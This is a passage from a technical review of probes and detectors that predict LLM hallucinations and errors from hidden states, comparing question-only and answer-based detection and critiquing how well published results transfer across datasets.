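Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested the effect of varied training data on a much larger scale. Their probes assess an answer supplied with the question, so the results apply to question-only detection only by analogy. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and trained on 41 of them, from 14 tasks. The other eight came from three tasks not used in training: short factual questions without a passage, summarisation, and sentence completion. They chose the probes' settings using only the training tasks.

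The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama 2 7B at the last token of the answer. One probe used logistic regression, and the other used the difference between two averages. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight test datasets. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
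| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| The same, plus examples from the test dataset | 79.1 | 71.6 |

The jump from the first row to the second exaggerates the benefit of variety, because TruthfulQA is an odd choice for a single training set. Its questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, unlike those in most other datasets. Liu and colleagues ran a fairer test by increasing the number of training tasks in steps from one to 14, and average accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose. The number of examples mattered much less. With 41 datasets, 10 examples from each (about 410 in total) worked about as well as 800 from each (about 33,000). This is what one would expect if the benefit of variety comes from cancelling out the peculiarities of each dataset.

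In the third row, adding other datasets from the same task raised one probe's score by two points and lowered the other's by one. This is some evidence against the view that the signal is tied to a kind of task, because if it were, the added datasets should have helped a great deal.

A probe still benefits from learning cues specific to a dataset. Adding examples from the test dataset to the training data raised the logistic regression's accuracy by almost eight points, and on XSum, a summarisation dataset, from 65.6% to 90.2%. The way the wrong answers were produced may explain this. Where a text-generation dataset supplied only a correct answer, Liu and colleagues mostly had GPT-4 Turbo write a convincing false one, so a probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead of falsehood. They used the same procedure for many datasets in the pool, so training on many of them would not remove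 this cue, which could also have raised the scores on unseen tasks.

More flexible detectors seem to gain more from training on a variety of tasks. Fine-tuning all of Llama 2's weights, as Kadavath and colleagues did with their models, worked less well than the probes with one training task, but reached 77.7% on the unseen tasks with all 14 training tasks. Asking Llama 2 7B whether the answer was correct gave 64.8%. Asking the 13B version gave 72.7%, only 1.2 points below the better probe.

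The analogy with question-only detection is loose because Liu and colleagues chose which answers to attach to the questions. If a question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, nothing in the question can predict the label, so the probe has to rely on the answer. A question-only detector instead has to predict from the question how well the model itself will answer. The advice to collect a few examples from many sources is the main part that carries over.

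Training on only two datasets helps much less. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained detectors on hidden states from the last token of the answer, using Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used three multiple-choice datasets and three short-answer ones, with each group covering factual recall, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. In each of 12 tests, they trained on two datasets from a group and tested on the third. Compared with training on the better of the two datasets alone, training on both changed the AUROC by between −0.036 and +0.019, with an average change of almost exactly zero. But compared with the average of the two single-dataset results, the mixture was better in 11 of the 12 tests, by 0.044 on average. Adding a second dataset thus mainly protected against picking the worse one, which is useful when nobody knows what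 the new questions will be like.

Mrykhin and Malykh's leave-one-dataset-out test also trains question-only probes on only two datasets at a time, so it can't show how well training on a wide mixture would work.

### High scores on a mixture

A high AUROC on pooled data does not show that a detector works across domains, though researchers sometimes report it as if it did. *Hallucination Detection via Internal Representations*, an online write-up by KrogoldAI that has not been peer reviewed, pools prompts from six datasets. Ministral 8B wrote 145,169 answers, and another language model judged whether the answers for five of the datasets were hallucinations. A classifier built from decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.910 using one middle layer.

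All six datasets appear in both the training and test data, in the same proportions, and each has the same hallucination rate in both. If hallucination rates differ between datasets, the detector can therefore use that difference as well in testing as in training, by recognising which dataset an example came from. A single pooled AUROC doesn't show how much of the score came from this. The detector also averages hidden states over only the answer tokens, so the experiment doesn't compare them with the question tokens.

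A detector's score on pooled datasets can be misleading. *The Kinematics of Factual Commitment in Llama 3.1 8B*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, describes a small experiment that nudged the model's hidden states to look for a boundary between true and false answers. A detector built on the results had an AUROC of 0.663 on questions pooled from several domains, but it had learned to tell which dataset a question came from, and it scored below chance within a single domain. The post is weak evidence, since the forum LessWrong rejected it on grounds of quality.

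The two results are compatible. Given the base rates for medals and cities, a detector that ranked every medal question as riskier than every city question would have an overall AUROC of 0.77, even if its AUROC within each topic were only 0.40.

The post also reports an AUROC of 0.462 for a detector that used only the prompt's hidden states, and concludes that the model hasn't yet committed to an answer at that point. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probe does well on trivia with the same model, so the low score is more likely due to a fault in the experiment. The post's most impressive claim, an AUROC above 0.89 on each of four domains left out of training, is for a probe trained on the first three tokens of the answer.

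### Balancing the labels

Balancing the training data removes the first sum from the formula for the pooled direction. The sum disappears when each dataset supplies the same share of the right answers as of the wrong ones (r_k = f_k), which happens when the fraction of right answers is the same in every dataset. That fraction doesn't have to be one half. Researchers can balance the data by discarding examples or by giving some of them more weight in training. Because balancing changes only the training data, it works for a predictor that sees only the question.

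Balancing a dataset by discarding examples can remove most of it. If a model gets 90% of the questions wrong, keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers leaves a fifth of the questions. But if question-only detectors need as few examples per dataset as Liu and colleagues' probes did, the loss may not matter much. Each of their datasets had both right and wrong answers, and chance accuracy was 50%, so their probes had little to gain from recognising which dataset an example came from. They didn't train on an unbalanced version for comparison, so their results don't show how much balancing contributed.

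Balancing between datasets also leaves shortcuts within them. Even if ParaRel had the same overall base rate as the rest of the pool, a detector could learn from it to recognise the domains where a model does badly. Preventing this would require balancing each domain and then each question type, which is impossible for a domain where the model gets everything wrong.

### Features that mean the same on every dataset

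Ha and Vo tried to give the detector inputs that transfer better across datasets than hidden states do, by adding a few numbers that mean the same thing whatever the topic. For multiple-choice questions, these were the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. Sorting removes information about which letter the model prefers. For short answers, they used the average and maximum, over the answer's tokens, of the token's negative log probability and the entropy of the model's distribution at that position.

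The experiments covered 36 combinations of model, training data and test dataset, with either one or two datasets used for training. Adding the new features to the hidden state raised AUROC in 32 of them. The average gain on short answers was 0.058 for Llama 2 and 0.040 for Mistral. On multiple choice it was 0.006 for Llama 2 and 0.025 for Mistral. All four decreases were for Llama 2 on tests that involved SWAG, a set of questions about what happens next in a described scene. None of these comparisons used the new features without the hidden state, so they don't show whether the hidden state still contributes anything on a new dataset.

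The 4,096 numbers from the hidden state can outweigh the four or five new ones. Ha and Vo therefore kept only the 300 hidden-state numbers that correlated best with correctness. They expected the new features to add most to this reduced set, less to the full hidden state and least to the hidden states of five layers together. Accuracy followed that order in seven of nine tests for three of the four combinations of model and question format, but in only three of nine for Llama 2 on multiple choice. Where the remedy failed, the detector had usually given the new features too little weight. It learns its weights from the training dataset, so they can't reflect which inputs will be more reliable on other datasets.

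The option probabilities are available as soon as the model has read a multiple-choice question, so a question-only detector could use them, much like Seo and colleagues' one-word method. The features for short answers helped more, but a question-only detector can't use them because the model has to write the answer first.

*ICR Probe* (2025) describes how the hidden state changes from layer to layer instead of what it contains. When the test dataset differed from the training dataset, the probe's AUROC fell by 8.61% on average, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states directly, and 11.67% for semantic entropy probes. The improvement is modest. Layers also update the hidden state while the model reads the question, so in principle one could compute similar features before the model answers, but this comparison doesn't test that.

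### Prompts that line up the signal

The remaining remedy changes the hidden states. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a model's hidden states mostly serve to predict the next word, so they mix information about truth with information about the topic. Their method, PRISM, puts each statement inside a question, "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?", and uses the hidden state at the end of that question. The detector needs training data from only one topic.

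They used six sets of true and false statements, on topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. For each topic, they computed the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements in Llama 2 7B. Without a prompt, the cosine similarities between topics' differences ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 and averaged 0.46. With a similar prompt that asked whether the statement was correct, the similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 and averaged 0.79.

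Detectors transferred better as a result. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one topic at a time and tested on the others, PRISM raised SAPLMA's average accuracy from 65.6% to 77.4%, and that of a simple averaging probe from 55.7% to 75.2%. Asking Llama 2 the question and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave only 61.7%, so the hidden state held information that was missing from the model's reply.

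They chose the wording using labels from all six topics, including those they later tested on, which slightly compromises the test. But the choice can't explain the whole gain, since each of the ten wordings they tried raised the averaging probe's accuracy to at least 69.3%. Transfer to new sentence structures was less even. After training on plain statements, the PRISM version of SAPLMA reached 73.5% on negated sentences, up from 48.6%, but only 53.3% on sentences joined by "or".

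PRISM needs a complete statement to judge, so it can't be used unchanged before the model answers. A question-only version could add a prompt such as "Can you answer this correctly?" after each question and use the hidden state at the last token instead of the model's yes or no. The gain might be smaller than PRISM's, because questions in a fixed template often end in the same token already. Without a prompt, PRISM's statements end in different words, which can affect the hidden state at the last token. To see whether the prompt helps where transfer from trivia is weakest, one could train on TriviaQA with and without it, then test both versions on LAMBADA or GSM8K.

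## How much accuracy is lost by not seeing the answer

Varied training data can't give a question-only detector information that only the answer contains. How much accuracy is lost as a result depends partly on how the model chooses its words. If it samples them at random, neither the question nor the hidden states the model computes from it can show whether a particular answer will be right. The best score a question-only detector can give is then p*(x), the probability that the model errs on question x.

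### The ceiling on a forecast

Suppose p* is 0.7 for half of the questions and 0.3 for the other half, and a detector knows these values exactly. The model answers each question once. The riskier half then supplies 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. If we draw one wrong and one right answer at random, the detector ranks them correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the wrong way round with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of pairs, both questions have the same risk and tie. The AUROC is

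0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70.

No question-only detector can do better on these questions, even with full access to the model. An output-based detector could in principle reach 1, because its input includes the answer the model gave.

The highest AUROC possible from the question alone is higher when the model is more consistent. If p*, the model's probability of answering a question wrong, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, predicting with the exact p* gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. If the model always fails on some questions and never on the others, the maximum is 1. An AUROC of 0.70 may therefore be the best possible on one dataset and mediocre on another, and we can't tell which without sampling several answers to each question.

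With deterministic decoding, where the model always picks its most likely token, the question and the model together determine the answer. Each p*(x) is then 0 or 1, and the ceiling is 1 for any dataset. But a probe is limited by what it can extract from hidden states that exist before the first word of the answer, because it has to predict the result of a computation the model hasn't finished. An output-based detector doesn't have to predict the answer, but it still needs information about whether the answer is correct. For example, a probe that reads "Ireland" after the Hungerford question may still fail to detect that the answer is wrong.

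### Short answers taken from a passage

Researchers disagree about whether the end of the prompt or the end of the answer is more informative to probe. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests both because of this disagreement, using prompts that mix Hindi and English. Miftakhova and Zaytsev provide the fullest comparison for short answers, with five models of up to 9 billion parameters and three datasets.

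Most of the probes described so far use the hidden state at a single token. Theirs is an attention probe, which uses the states h_1, ..., h_n of all the prompt's tokens at one layer. It learns a vector q and gives token j the weight

α_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k).

The weights add up to 1, so Σ α_j h_j is an average in which the tokens that best match q count most. Logistic regression then turns this average into a risk score. For Qwen 2.5 7B on SQuAD, this method had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.586 for an ordinary linear probe. But the linear probe used the last layer and weighted every token equally, which is a weak baseline when most of the prompt is a passage.

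Miftakhova and Zaytsev also trained the probe to predict the share of wrong answers among ten sampled answers, instead of whether the model's most likely answer is wrong. They use this share to estimate p*(x) and prove that it is the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance. For a question with p* = 0.5, its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 0.16, compared with 0.5 for a single sampled answer. These "soft targets" are equivalent to the repeated questions with mixed labels on which Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), although the paper presents them as new.

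To measure how much seeing the answer helps, Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a second attention probe on the hidden states of the answer's tokens. The table gives AUROCs before and after the answer, with soft targets in both cases.

| Model | SQuAD, before / after | Natural Questions, before / after | HotpotQA, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.692 / 0.801 | 0.663 / 0.680 | 0.625 / 0.681 |
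| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.802 / 0.833 | 0.712 / 0.744 | 0.588 / 0.727 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.857 / 0.875 | 0.815 / 0.773 | 0.748 / 0.748 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.770 / 0.821 | 0.741 / 0.744 | 0.655 / 0.728 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.780 / 0.785 | 0.716 / 0.725 | 0.633 / 0.693 |

On average, the probe that sees the answer is better by 0.043 on SQuAD, 0.004 on Natural Questions and 0.065 on HotpotQA. The test sets contain 1,057 to 1,500 questions each, so differences of about 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The gap of 0.139 for Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA is too large to attribute to chance.

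For Qwen 3.5 9B on Natural Questions, the earlier probe beats the later one by 0.042, even though anyone who has the answer also has the question. This can happen because the later probe uses only the answer's tokens. Their hidden states draw on the prompt, but a short answer has few tokens, and some of the information in the passage may not reach them. The experiment therefore compares two different sources of information. Measuring what the answer adds would require a probe that uses the tokens of both the prompt and the answer, which the paper does not include.

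Training on soft targets, here the error rate over ten sampled answers, also narrows the gap. With right-or-wrong labels, the probe with access to the answer leads by 0.060 AUROC on SQuAD and 0.018 on Natural Questions. Soft targets raise the average AUROC before the answer by 0.031 and 0.022, respectively, but raise it after the answer by only 0.014 and 0.007. This is expected because the error rate describes the question, whereas an output-based detector is scored on one particular answer.

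Some of the HotpotQA figures look unreliable. Soft targets and ordinary labels give the same AUROC to four decimal places for three of the five models after the answer, and for two models before it. Separately trained probes would rarely agree so closely, so the table may repeat one set of results in place of the other. Llama 2's AUROC with ten samples is also inconsistent, at 0.655 in the main results but 0.591 in a separate experiment on the number of samples. The large gap for Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't depend on these entries, since it is 0.146 with ordinary labels.

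Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that the loss grows as answers become longer and need more complex reasoning. Their evidence is better for complexity than for length. HotpotQA's answers are short, but its questions require combining several facts. On RAGTruth, a set of long responses based on retrieved documents, the probe run before the answer did about as well as the one run after it for two models, and better for a third (0.673 against 0.604). However, neither probe predicted errors well there.

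These results are also less relevant than they first appear to a question like the one about Hungerford. The prompt supplies a paragraph and asks for a short answer based on it. In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase from that paragraph, and for Natural Questions the researchers supplied the dataset's "long answer", a passage that contains the short one. The probe therefore predicts whether the model will find an answer in a text, not whether it has stored one. The most important text is available before the model starts to write, which probably helps the earlier probe.

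Miftakhova and Zaytsev also trained and tested each probe on a single dataset. SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and they split the questions at random, so a probe could train on some questions about a passage and be tested on others. An attention probe reads the whole prompt, so it could learn which passages are hard for the model. They did not compare the attention probe with a text encoder like the one Seo and colleagues used. The small average gap on SQuAD may partly reflect cues that only work on passages the probe saw in training.

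### Two earlier comparisons

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, compared signals from a model's inputs, outputs and internal state. They asked six open models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters trivia questions and questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces, without supplying a passage.

The input signal was an attribution score for each word of the question, which estimates its influence on the next token. The researchers expected correct answers to depend on a few key words and hallucinations to depend on many. When Falcon 40B correctly placed the resort of Sliema in Malta, for example, the scores were concentrated on "town" and "island". The output signal was the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens. The internal signal was either attention scores or the activations of a fully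 connected layer.

The mean AUROC across the 24 combinations of model and dataset was 0.482 for input attributions, 0.655 for output probabilities, 0.708 for attention scores and 0.725 for activations. The Sliema example therefore didn't reflect a general pattern. The activations also predicted hallucinations better than the output probabilities computed from them, perhaps because those probabilities mostly concern the next token, which was a line break in almost every response.

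Despite its name, the output signal comes from the same moment as the others, after the model has read the question but before it has written anything. So the main results don't show how much seeing the answer would help. Snyder and colleagues report that averaging signals over all the generated tokens, or using the last one, brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary tests. But the responses could run to 100 tokens, and Orgad and colleagues later found the strongest signal at the few tokens that state the answer, so averaging over the whole response could easily dilute it.

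They also tested SelfCheckGPT, an output-based method that compares an answer with 20 further samples. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.58. The sampling was nearly deterministic, which left little disagreement to detect, but more random sampling didn't help on the one model they tried it with. A method that uses the answer can therefore still do worse than a probe that doesn't.

*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like a much larger loss. In one of its datasets, a passage contradicts what the model has stored, for example by saying that human cells have 2 chromosomes when the model has stored the correct number, 46. The model should follow the passage, so a preference for the stored answer counts as a hallucination. Linear classifiers trained on Llama 2 7B's hidden states before the answer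 did much better than chance at most layers, but were far from perfect. With an answer appended to the prompt, accuracy rose above 90% at most layers.

However, this test was easier than detecting a real mistake. Simhi and colleagues appended the passage's answer to every example labeled "grounded" and the stored answer to every example labeled "hallucination". A classifier could get the label right by checking whether the appended answer appears in the passage. It would label "2" as grounded and "46" as a hallucination without detecting anything about how the model came to prefer one of them. Seeing the answer helps a lot when the prompt contains the correct answer, but this test can't show how much it helps when the model has to answer from memory.

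The second dataset consists of trivia questions that Llama 2 normally answers correctly. The prompts start with three questions and wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France, to provoke errors. Classifiers trained on one dataset to detect hallucinations before the model answers did poorly on the other. This fits the view that the signals are specific to a kind of task, since ignoring a passage and following bad examples are different failures. A classifier trained on Goat 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, did better than chance on Llama 2 itself, but worse than one trained on Llama 2.

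### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they state an answer, so a detector could make its forecast before the reasoning starts or at any point during it. If r is the reasoning so far, the best possible score is p(x, r), the probability of a wrong answer given the question x and that reasoning. The average of p(x, r) over all the reasoning the model might write is p*(x).

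Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem begin with the right equation and fail 10% of the time, while the other half begin with a mistake and fail 90% of the time. Before the model starts, every attempt has a 50% chance of failing. After the first step, a good detector could tell the two kinds of attempt apart. Longer reasoning allows more steps that change the chance of failure, so forecasts made at the start would probably be less accurate.

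*LLMs Encode Their Failures* finds some evidence of this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model whose reasoning effort can be low, medium or high. On mathematics problems, a linear probe that reads the prompt has an AUROC of 0.78 at low effort, 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. From low to high effort, the share of problems the model solves by majority vote over five attempts rises from 86.6% to 92.0%. On programming tasks, where extra effort raises the success rate only from 77% to 79%, the AUROC barely changes (0.71 at low effort and 0.69 at high).

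A small neural network reaches 0.76 at high effort in mathematics, which the paper takes as a sign that the information is still present but in a less simple form. That may be right, but the network scores only 0.67 at medium effort, and it has few errors to learn from at high effort, where only 8% of problems are unsolved. The network is worse than the linear probe at predicting the model's success rate on competition problems. Its rank correlation with the actual rate falls from 0.44 at low effort to 0.11 at high effort, while the linear probe's falls from 0.58 to 0.40.

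At every level of effort, linear probes on the same hidden states predict equally well how hard a competition problem is for human students, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84. The model therefore still seems to represent general difficulty when it can reason at length, but difficulty is then less useful for predicting whether it will succeed.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's correctness can be predicted at different points in its reasoning. They trained a small neural network on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, taken at the end of the prompt and after each tenth of the response. The three sets of mathematics problems contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so chance accuracy is 50%. The first column of figures is for BERT, an older language model that classified only the text of the prompt.

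| Model and dataset | BERT, prompt only (%) | Probe, prompt only (%) | Halfway (%) | After 90% (%) | Complete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
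| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

The probe's average accuracy is 68.2% before the model starts writing, 68.5% halfway through, 69.8% after nine tenths and 74.0% at the end. Most of the gain comes in the last tenth, where the model usually states its answer. Accuracy jumps for Mistral on AQuA, a multiple-choice set, because when Mistral's result matches none of the options, it often writes that the question must contain a mistake, and that statement is easy to detect from the text alone.

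The reasoning may still contain useful information, even though accuracy is flat over the first half. For each dataset, Afzal and colleagues chose the layer that performed best before generation and used it throughout, which favours the early forecasts. They also cut responses off at 512 tokens. If the grader counted unfinished solutions as wrong, a probe could do well at the start by detecting problems that need long solutions.

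The same limit is a bigger problem in David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, which reports that a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The model, Qwen3 8B, wrote at most 512 tokens on each of 1,500 problems from the MATH dataset, and 566 responses reached that limit. It got about 620 problems wrong. Many of those errors may therefore be solutions it had no room to finish.

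The choice of problems also makes a high score easier. Half came from the two easiest levels, where the model was right 85.1% of the time, and half from the two hardest, where it was right 32.1% of the time. The hard half therefore supplies about 82% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. A detector that knew only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of

(1 + 0.82 − 0.27)/2 ≈ 0.77.

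The probe's AUROC is 0.77 on the easier half of the problems and 0.72 on the harder half, so it detects more than difficulty. But four tokens are hardly enough to begin a solution, and most of the forecast presumably comes from the question. David gives no score for the prompt alone, so we can't tell whether those tokens add anything. The probe's overall AUROC falls later in the reasoning, but the model has finished the easier problems by then, so the early and late scores cover different sets of problems.

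*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) finds that the forecast improves as the model approaches an answer. A reasoning model often reaches an intermediate answer, checks it and carries on, so the study divides the reasoning into chunks that each end in such an answer. For a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, a probe predicts whether the next intermediate answer will be correct with a peak accuracy of 79%. Its accuracy is 14% lower than this peak a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10% lower at the halfway point and 5% lower just before the end. The probe forecasts only the next intermediate answer, which the model may still revise.

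*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe's accuracy after the first step of reasoning with its accuracy after all of it. For Qwen 2.5 3B on MATH problems, the AUROC is 0.787 after one step and 0.800 at the end, but with only 89 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.634 to 0.840. The loss is larger for a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, with an AUROC of 0.686 after the first step and 0.852 for complete responses. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average difference between the probe's scores for right and wrong responses grows from 0.11 to 0.38 during the reasoning.

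They also sampled five responses to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong responses to the same problem. A detector that sees only the question would give both the same score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average error score was 0.561 for wrong responses and 0.363 for right ones, across the 24 problems with both kinds. The difference was similar for the two smaller Qwen models but only 0.048 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The reasoning therefore seems to reveal information about an attempt that wasn't available from the question. For the DeepSeek model, right responses had the higher average error score, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong responses, too few to show whether the same holds for models trained to reason at length.

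## Whether detectors that see the answer carry over better

Seeing the answer should help a detector on a familiar dataset, but it may not help on a new one. A trained output-based detector learns from graded answers, just as a question-only detector does. The model's hidden states while it writes the answer still carry information about the prompt, so the detector can learn the same shortcuts. Orgad and colleagues' probes had access to the answer but still transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills.

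### A shortcut in RAGTruth

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in RAGTruth, the set of long responses based on supplied material. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from data in labelled fields (JSON). Human annotators marked the parts of each response that the material didn't support. For example, one prompt lists a restaurant as having no WiFi, but Llama 2 7B's description says it has free WiFi.

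ReDeEP was the best published detector on RAGTruth. It estimates how much the model's attention draws on the supplied text and how much its feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) change the prediction. A response is supposed to be more likely to contain a hallucination when the model relies less on the text and more on knowledge stored in its weights.

Dubanowska and colleagues compared the published detectors with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. For Llama 2 7B, this rule has an AUROC of 0.712, while the published scores of four detectors range from 0.704 to 0.746. The rule works because the base rates differ so much. Judging by the precision of detectors that flagged every response, about 82% of the business descriptions in the test set contain a hallucination, compared with about 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. If the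 three tasks are equally common, the descriptions supply 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the others, which gives an AUROC of

(1 + 0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.

This shortcut is entirely visible in the prompt, so a question-only detector could use it too. A linear probe on Llama 2's last layer identified the JSON prompts perfectly.

Dubanowska and colleagues scored each task separately to control for the shortcut. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. The row for task type is 0.5 within each task because task type doesn't vary there.

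| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

ReDeEP's pooled score is higher than its score on any single task, and on business descriptions it ranks hallucinated responses as less likely to be hallucinated than the others. Plain logistic regression beats both ReDeEP and SAPLMA, a small neural network, on every task. The results are more mixed on Llama 3 8B, where logistic regression performs at chance on business descriptions, but no complex method is consistently better on that model.

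### From RAGTruth to SQuAD and back

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD's short questions about passages. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROCs were 0.514 for logistic regression, 0.485 for the sparse-autoencoder features, 0.552 for SAPLMA and 0.516 for ReDeEP. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth gave 0.448 for logistic regression and 0.500 for the sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers conclude that the detectors respond to cues specific to a task or dataset.

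Some of these figures probably exaggerate the failure. The AUROCs for logistic regression seem to come from yes-or-no predictions rather than risk scores, because several of them equal the recall to four decimal places (both are 0.6900 on RAGTruth's questions, for example). An AUROC computed this way is the average of the share of wrong answers the detector flags and the share of right answers it passes. If a cutoff learned on one dataset puts every answer in the other on the same side, this average is 0.5, however well the scores rank the answers. This seems to have happened to the sparse-autoencoder classifier trained on SQuAD, which flagged every hallucinated response in RAGTruth and scored exactly 0.5 on each task.

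Another reason ReDeEP's result is hard to interpret is that its AUROC is also 0.516 in the paper's evaluation within SQuAD. The method doesn't seem to work on that dataset at all, so the result can't show whether transfer hurts it. A test between RAGTruth and a third dataset, Dolly, is more informative. On Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP reached 0.622 on Dolly with settings tuned on Dolly, but 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. A method without a trained classifier can therefore still depend on a dataset through a few tuned settings.

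SAPLMA provides the clearest evidence of poor transfer, with an AUROC on SQuAD only slightly better than chance. It too flagged every hallucinated answer there, but its AUROC wasn't exactly 0.5, so the figure presumably reflects how its scores ranked the answers.

The two datasets also differ in how their answers were labelled. Annotators judged RAGTruth's long responses by whether any part lacked support, whereas Llama 3 70B judged the SQuAD answers by comparing them with a reference. Moving a detector from RAGTruth to SQuAD therefore changes the task, the response length and the definition of "hallucination" all at once. Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that some detectors may transfer well between particular datasets, or when hallucination is defined more narrowly, for example as untruthful answers only.

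### Neurons that predict errors

Feed-forward layers expand each hidden state into thousands of intermediate numbers, called neurons. Earlier work found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the same neurons predict hallucinations on other kinds of questions.

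They give neuron j the score

s_j = a_j · ‖w_j‖,

where a_j is its activation and w_j is the vector of weights that carries it back into the hidden state. A neuron scores highly if it is very active and its output weights are large. A logistic regression then predicts errors from the scores of all the neurons in the model, with a penalty λ Σ|β_j| on its weights β. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons that keep a nonzero weight are the "hallucination neurons".

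The paper doesn't specify at which tokens the researchers read the neurons, or whether the input included the model's answer, so the detector could be question-only or output-based.

The researchers used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets, which they call domains: trivia, legal holdings, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and vulnerabilities in code. They trained on each domain and tested on all six, which gives 36 pairs per model and 180 in total. The average AUROC is 0.783 for the 30 pairs where the training and test domains are the same, and 0.563 for the other 150. The gap between these averages varies by model, from 0.160 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 for Phi 3.5 Mini, with no clear relation to model size.

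Vaddi and Vaddi infer that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But the datasets also differ in task. In the financial dataset, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, which doesn't test financial knowledge, and "hallucination" means choosing a wrong label out of three. Only the trivia questions ask for a free-form factual answer. The results therefore fit a signal that depends on the kind of task at least as well as one that depends on the subject.

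The answer format may also matter. Transfer was best between law and science, with average AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. For Mistral 7B, the AUROCs were 0.873 and 0.845, close to its scores within each domain. The researchers suggest that both subjects require structured logical reasoning. But the law and science datasets are also the only multiple-choice ones, so the detector may have learned something about how a model chooses between lettered options.

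Format could also explain some of the AUROCs below 0.5, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to neurons that predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often on one dataset and "no" too often on another. A detector that can identify the model's answer will learn from the first dataset that "yes" is risky, then tend to rate correct answers in the second as riskier than wrong ones. The lowest value, 0.210 for Nemotron Mini 4B from code to moral judgement, comes from two datasets with yes-or-no labels, but it is based on only 66 test examples and a classifier that scored just 0.563 on code itself.

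The averages are more reliable than the individual results. For Llama 3.1 8B on financial sentiment, the transfer table gives an AUROC of 0.890 within the domain, while a separate robustness check gives 0.662. But over all 30 combinations of model and domain, the two sets of results average 0.783 and 0.793.

The choice of neurons is also unstable. Retraining with a different random seed produced sets that shared, on average, only 47% of the neurons found in either one, so two domains could yield different neurons even if they had the same underlying signal. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons, the hallucination rate changed by only about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons therefore seem to indicate errors rather than cause them.

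### From HaluEval to TriviaQA

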